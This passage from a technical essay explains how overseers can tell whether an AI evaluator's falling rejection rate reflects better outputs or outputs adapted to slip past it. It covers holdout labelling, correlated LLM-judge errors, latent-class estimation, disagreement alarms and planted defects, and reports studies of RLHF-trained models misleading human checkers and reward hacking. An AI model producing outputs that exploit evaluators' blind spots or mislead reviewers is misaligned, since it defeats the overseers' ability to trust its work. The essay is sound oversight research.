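Holdout labels are still needed when the evaluator agrees well with people overall. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six LLMs grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a random sample, kappa between this panel and trained human raters was 0.66, commonly described as substantial agreement. The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human ratings of all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The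 panel was too generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. After a PPI correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

An overseer comparing two months faces the same problem as someone comparing two topics. A single agreement figure across both months could look reassuring even if the evaluator had become more lenient in the second month.

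### Several causes in one month

Holdout labels are most useful when several things have changed at once, as in the mixed case, where the outputs have improved but more defects get past the evaluator. With enough labels on current outputs, an overseer can estimate the defect rate and both of the evaluator's error rates, but can't tell from the labels why the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%.

The reference set can separate the loss due to drift from the loss due to a change in the defects. In the earlier comparison of old and new evaluators, drift accounted for all of it. Suppose instead that the current evaluator still catches 70% of the defective outputs in the reference set and wrongly rejects 3% of the sound ones. The drop from 80% to 70% is then drift, because both rates are for the same outputs. The further drop to 60% reflects a difference between old and new defects, since the current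 evaluator produced both the 70% and the 60%. The table adds the changes one at a time.

| | Defect rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Rejection rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Outputs improve | 14% | 80% | 5% | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| Evaluator drifts | 14% | 70% | 3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Outputs adapt | 14% | 60% | 3% | 11% | 6.3% |

Improvement accounts for half of the fall in rejections and alone would have cut the escape rate by a third. Adaptation accounts for only 1.4 of the 9 points, but it raises the escape rate as much as drift does. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the changes are counted. The operator may be able to reverse the drift by lowering the threshold, but restoring the rest of the catch rate probably requires an evaluator that can detect the new defects.

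Rogan–Gladen would underestimate the defect rate here too. It gives 8% with the starting error rates and 12% with the more recent rates from the reference set. The true rate is 14%, and the second estimate is still too low because the reference set contains no adapted outputs.

Splitting the loss requires many labels. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 60%, an overseer needs about 280 defective outputs in the reference set and as many in the current sample. Finding that many at a defect rate of 14% means labelling 2,000 random outputs. A drop from 80% to 35%, as under cause C, would be detectable with about 15 defective outputs in each, or 75 random labels at a defect rate of 20%. Most overseers will be able to detect severe adaptation but not split a moderate loss precisely.

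Nor do labels show whether the new defects are an adaptation to the verdicts or just the subtler mistakes of a better system.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

All these calculations assume that outputs are chosen for labeling at random within the accepted and rejected groups. The outputs that human approvers read closely aren't a random sample, because approvers look harder at work that seems suspicious. Treating them as one would overstate the escape rate. Begg and Greenes's correction doesn't solve this, because it assumes that only the verdict influenced which outputs were checked.

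The safest method is to have a program randomly select outputs when the system submits them, before the evaluator gives a verdict, and save exactly what the evaluator saw. If the operator samples from finished work instead, the sample will miss rejected drafts that the system later repaired. Recording each output's attempt number also helps, because later attempts can have much higher escape rates than first ones.

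Labellers should not see the evaluator's verdict. If they do, they may look for faults in rejected outputs and skim accepted ones. If this made them miss half of the defects in accepted outputs under cause C, the escape rate would appear to be 7.3% instead of 14.6%, and the catch rate 52% instead of 35%.

It is hard to check afterwards whether this has happened. Ravikumar's labelling form displayed an LLM judge's verdict, so Ravikumar later had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden. The new labels matched the originals in 94.9% of cases. But the second form also offered partly different catalogue entries, and the sample had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely, but does not claim that the display had no influence.

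Labellers also shouldn't know which month an output comes from. People's standards can shift as defects become rarer, and they may expect a newer system to do better. If labellers judge outputs from both months in one shuffled batch, any change in their standard affects both months equally. In Arawjo's example, the raters didn't know which group an essay belonged to.

False alarms by labellers matter most when few defects remain. If labellers wrongly call 2% of sound outputs defective, an escape rate of 1.8% will look like 3.8%. Such a sample has so few reported defects that a second person can check them all with little effort. Such a check doesn't help if the labellers can't judge the work at all.

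The labels, like the reference set, must not be used to train either the evaluator or the producing system. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the labels people use to adjust a judge from those they use to test it.

Unlike a reference set, a holdout sample needs to stay secret only until the overseer has calculated the month's figures. The overseer can then let engineers use the labels to repair the evaluator, as long as the next month's sample is new. Splitting each sample in advance, with one part for measurement and one for repairs, lets engineers start sooner.

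### Sampling what passed

Social media companies have the same problem on a larger scale. The number of posts a platform removes may fall because people post less harmful material or because its filters miss more of it. In 2018 Facebook began publishing estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that were of rule-breaking material. Reviewers labelled random samples of viewed content, so the estimates included material the filters had missed. Pinterest takes a daily sample for the same purpose and uses an LLM for most of the labelling.

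Prevalence counts views instead of posts, and the distinction can matter for other outputs. Under cause A, 16 of 890 accepted outputs are defective, or 1.8%. Suppose people use each accepted output ten times, except for one defective piece of code that they use 1,000 times. Defective outputs then account for about 12% of all use. An overseer who cares about harm to users should sample from uses, or sample outputs in proportion to how often people use them.

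Random sampling is inefficient when defects are very rare. If 1 in 1,000 accepted outputs is defective, labelling 1,000 of them will find one defect on average and often none. The overseer can select more of the outputs that seem risky, such as those the evaluator nearly rejected, as long as every output has a known chance of selection. Each labelled output is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an output with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 outputs.

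This saves labels only if defective outputs tend to get high risk scores. The evaluator may accept adapted outputs most confidently. If the overseer samples only 1 in 500 of those, each defect in the sample adds 500 to the estimated total, and a sample that happens to contain none will make the evaluator look much better than it is. Basing the score on something other than the evaluator, such as the importance of the code that an output changes, avoids relying on the evaluator to find its own mistakes.

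## When no label can be trusted

Holdout labels can show whether outputs have improved or adapted to the evaluator only if the labellers can recognise defects. They may miss defects if the work is too long to read closely, needs expertise they lack, or argues well for a wrong answer. The labellers are then another imperfect evaluator, with their own catch rate and false alarm rate, and both rates can change when the outputs do.

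### Labellers who approve wrong work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured such a change. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

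| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

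Suppose the labellers in the running example were as easy to persuade as the readers in the second row. At the start they would recognise 53% of the defects among accepted outputs, so the true escape rate of 5% would look like 2.7%. Under cause C they would recognise only 30%, so the true rate of 14.6% would look like 4.4%. Even if they never marked a good output as defective, an overseer would need about 670 of their labels to detect the rise, compared with about 50 from accurate labellers.

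Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passage. The system could therefore learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When they retrained a newer model with full passages and general chatbot preferences as the reward, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and they saw no reward hacking. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study.

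This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The finding that people approved more of the wrong answers still holds, whatever made those answers persuasive. The faulty set-up also resembles work that nobody can check, where neither the system nor the source of its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Later studies of human judgement have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more AI answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people correct the AI's errors, though more than half still went uncorrected. On questions from a law school entrance test, people corrected 47.5% of the errors when they saw an explanation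 and 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer.

Asking labellers to justify their verdicts is a weak safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. On contested questions, the verdict can also depend on which labellers are included. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

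Giving people more time sometimes solves the problem. Readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' questions, so people could do the task, but not reliably in three minutes. The other methods here are for work where more time wouldn't be enough or isn't available.

### The argument from agreement

An overseer without labels may ask several AI evaluators and trust whatever they all accept. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of defective outputs and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. All three miss a given defective output with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 of them defective, they unanimously accept about 686 sound ones and fewer than 2 defective ones. About 0.2% of the accepted outputs are defective, compared with 5% for one evaluator.

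Language models' errors are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

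A formula from survey sampling converts such correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli's nine judges had a ρ of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6.

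Hard or ambiguous items could explain some of this, since they make any group of judges err together. But when Kohli allowed for difficulty, most of the shortfall in accuracy remained. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4 to 6 independent ones, so people also share errors, but to a lesser extent.

Choosing evaluators from different companies doesn't help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons between a better and a worse response. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same comparison 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

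In the running example, two independent evaluators would both miss 4% of defective outputs. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss

0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%.

If the two evaluators' false rejections are equally correlated, the escape rate among outputs that both accept is 3.4%, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. A second evaluator is still worth having, but it lowers the escape rate by only about a third, rather than the four fifths expected with independent errors.

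Better models seem to make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how much more often two models agreed than their accuracies would produce by chance, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among models from different developers, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and describes two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

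Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A rejection rate could therefore fall because the operator replaced the producing system with one that makes no fewer mistakes but shares more of them with the evaluator.

Combining judges of different abilities may help more than combining judges of different brands. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of much weaker open models. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three strong models above (93.3%), because the weak judges also added errors.

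A second evaluator can still reveal that outputs have adapted to the first one's quirks, provided the second evaluator's verdicts have never influenced the outputs. If its rejection rate stays level while the first evaluator's falls, the outputs have probably not improved. If both rates fall, the outputs may have improved, or they may benefit from errors that both evaluators make, as the wrong answers in Zhou's experiments did.

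*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose two judges give an output 7 and 9 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, with one judge a point too low and the other a point too high. Or it may be 5, with the judges two and four points too high. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. Averaging gives 8 either way, because it removes only the part of the error that differs between judges.

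### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent-class estimation treats the true state of each output, defective or sound, as a hidden (latent) class, and infers the defect rate and the evaluators' error rates from how often their verdicts agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979.

Suppose three evaluators share the same unknown catch rate and false rejection rate. In the starting month, each rejects 20% of outputs, any two both reject 13%, and all three reject 10.25%. If their errors are independent given the true state of the output, then

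d·s + (1 − d)·f = 0.20

d·s² + (1 − d)·f² = 0.13

d·s³ + (1 − d)·f³ = 0.1025.

Solving these three equations for their three unknowns gives the true values, d = 20%, s = 80% and f = 5%, without anyone labelling an output. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the evaluators reject mostly sound outputs, so the analyst must assume that s is greater than f. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the equivalent assumption when one model judges each item several times.

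Dawid and Skene's method lets error rates differ between evaluators. It starts with a guess about which outputs are defective, such as the majority verdict on each. It then estimates each evaluator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the probability that each output is defective, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Three evaluators are just enough, because their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (the defect rate and two error rates per evaluator). Two evaluators give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the analyst needs more data or assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two LLM classifiers and starts it from 400 human labels. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two evaluators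 are enough if they judge two groups of items with different defect rates and make errors at the same rates in both. The groups could be documentation changes and bug fixes, but evaluators probably make errors at different rates on the two.

Shared errors can make the method give a wrong answer without any sign that it is wrong. Suppose all three evaluators' catch rates fall to 35%, as under cause C. If each misses its own random 65% of defects, the method still works. Now suppose that 120 of the 200 defective outputs have a subtle fault that none of the evaluators can detect. They reject 5% of these 120, the same rate as for sound outputs, and still catch 80% of the other 80. Each evaluator then catches 6 + 64 = 70 of the 200, which is again 35%. The table shows how many of 1,000 outputs receive each number of rejections, rounded to whole outputs.

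| Evaluators that reject | A: better outputs | C: separate misses | C: shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 741 | 789 |
| One | 132 | 197 | 132 |
| Two | 37 | 53 | 37 |
| All three | 41 | 9 | 41 |
| **Defect rate the method reports** | **8%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| **True defect rate** | **8%** | **20%** | **20%** |

The outer columns are identical, so no analysis of these verdicts could distinguish them. The method would give a defect rate of 8% and a catch rate of 80%, as it would under cause A. Judging more outputs would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

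Researchers have relaxed the independence assumption in several ways. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows errors to share causes that are visible in the text, such as its length or style. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges, with Dawid and Skene's method as a special case. These models can help when some judges share more errors than others, or when the cause of the errors is visible, but they can't detect a fault that every judge misses. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer therefore drop the independence assumption and only bound the defect rate, as described earlier.

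Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on the nine-judge panel. It was right less often than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% compared with 72.0%) and slightly more often on another (89.5% compared with 88.7%). The best single judge did better on both datasets, but finding that judge requires labels.

### Alarms from disagreement

Disagreement between evaluators supports a firmer conclusion than agreement, because if one accepts an output and another rejects it, one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this fact. The overseer sets a minimum standard for the evaluators, and a program checks whether any possible set of correct answers would let all of them meet it. If none would, at least one evaluator falls below the standard. The check needs no labels and doesn't assume the evaluators are independent,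 and it can't give a false alarm as long as correct answers exist.

Suppose two evaluators judge the same ten outputs. Evaluator 1 rejects eight and evaluator 2 rejects one. The standard requires each to judge correctly more than half of the defective outputs and more than half of the sound ones. Nobody knows how many outputs are defective, so the program tries every possible number.

| Defective outputs, if the true number is | Can evaluator 1 meet the standard? | Can evaluator 2 meet the standard? |
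|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 to 6 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | Yes | No |

If two or more outputs are defective, evaluator 2 can't have caught more than half of them, because it rejected only one output. If six or fewer are defective, at least four are sound, and evaluator 1 can't have accepted more than half of those, because it accepted only two outputs. The evaluators therefore can't both pass in any row, so the alarm sounds. The alarm doesn't show which evaluator is at fault, because that depends on the unknown number of defective outputs.

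Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a group of researchers had each graded every comparison as a win for one side or a tie. The totals alone proved that the two graders could not both be at least 50% right on every kind of grade. Votes by human experts, which the alarm did not use, confirmed this by showing that one grader had recognised only one of seven ties.

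Now suppose that both evaluators reject the same two of the ten outputs. If exactly those two are defective, both evaluators are right about all ten. The program can't exclude that possibility, so it raises no alarm, even if both have missed five other defects. Corrada-Emmanuel notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) that no evaluation can be ruled out when evaluators agree completely.

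For a standard of overall accuracy, the overseer can simply count disagreements, since each one is an error by one of the two. The evaluator in the running example starts with an accuracy of 92%, or 80 errors per 1,000 outputs. Two evaluators that both meet this standard can disagree on at most 160 outputs. The number of disagreements to expect depends on what has happened:

- **At the start**, with independent errors, they disagree on about 140 outputs, and there is no alarm.
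- **If outputs adapt to one evaluator only**, so that it catches 35% of defects and the other still catches 80%, they disagree on about 194. The alarm sounds.
- **If outputs adapt to a fault that neither can see**, they disagree on about 113, and there is no alarm.

In the last case, both evaluators have become much worse, yet they disagree less than they did at the start. An overseer who took growing agreement as a good sign would therefore be most reassured when the evaluators' shared blind spot was largest.

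### Planted defects

An overseer who can't recognise defects can sometimes still test the evaluator by planting them. The overseer adds a fault to an output and submits it among ordinary ones, knowing the right verdict because the fault was added deliberately. Software engineers have long planted bugs to test reviewers and test suites, and airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

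If the evaluator rejects 80 of 100 planted defects, its catch rate on such defects is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. If the planted defects are like the real ones, that rate is high enough to show, using the earlier bounds, that the outputs in the running example have improved.

Planted defects can also yield an estimate of the defect rate if people are able to confirm the evaluator's rejections. This is often easier than judging accepted work, because a rejection names a specific fault. Then

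number of real defects = confirmed real defects among the rejections / catch rate.

Under cause A, the evaluator rejects 64 real defects per 1,000 outputs and catches 80% of the planted ones, which gives an estimate of 64 / 0.8 = 80 real defects. Under cause C, it rejects 70 and catches 35%, which gives 70 / 0.35 = 200. Both estimates are correct, and neither requires anyone to label an accepted output.

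The same method can test human reviewers. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). The earlier example of reduced inspection assumed that human approvers catch 70% of the defects in what they read. If they caught 44%, 73 defective outputs per 1,000 would be released under cause C instead of 39, even with full human review.

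The operator must remove the planted items before anyone uses them and leave them out of the rejection rate. The producing system shouldn't learn from the verdicts on them. The faults have to look natural, because an evaluator may reject a clumsy one just because it looks odd. Planting too many could change how human reviewers judge everything else, since people's standards shift with how common defects are.

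The main weakness is that planted faults may not resemble the ones that adaptation produces. In the running example, the evaluator catches 95% of obvious defects and 20% of subtle ones. Suppose the overseer plants four obvious defects for every subtle one, which was the true mix at the start. The evaluator will catch 80% of the planted defects in any month. Under cause C, the overseer would estimate 70 / 0.8, or about 88, defects per 1,000 outputs when there are really 200, and would wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

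Wen and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch when they tested a detector that looks for signs of flawed code in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of detector worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. In Wen and colleagues' test, it did little better than guessing on flawed programs that arose from their own training. Chandna and colleagues showed that this training had faults, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a detector that works on deliberately trained flaws will also work on flaws that arise in other ways.

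An overseer could make planted faults more realistic by training a separate copy of the producing system to get past a copy of the evaluator. The training would use tasks where a program can check the answers, and the overseer would plant the wrong answers that the evaluator accepted. To measure the current evaluator's catch rate fairly, the overseer would need to train against an older or different evaluator, because the current one will accept answers that were selected for passing it. Even then, the faults would come from tasks that a program can check, and faults in work that nobody can check may be different.
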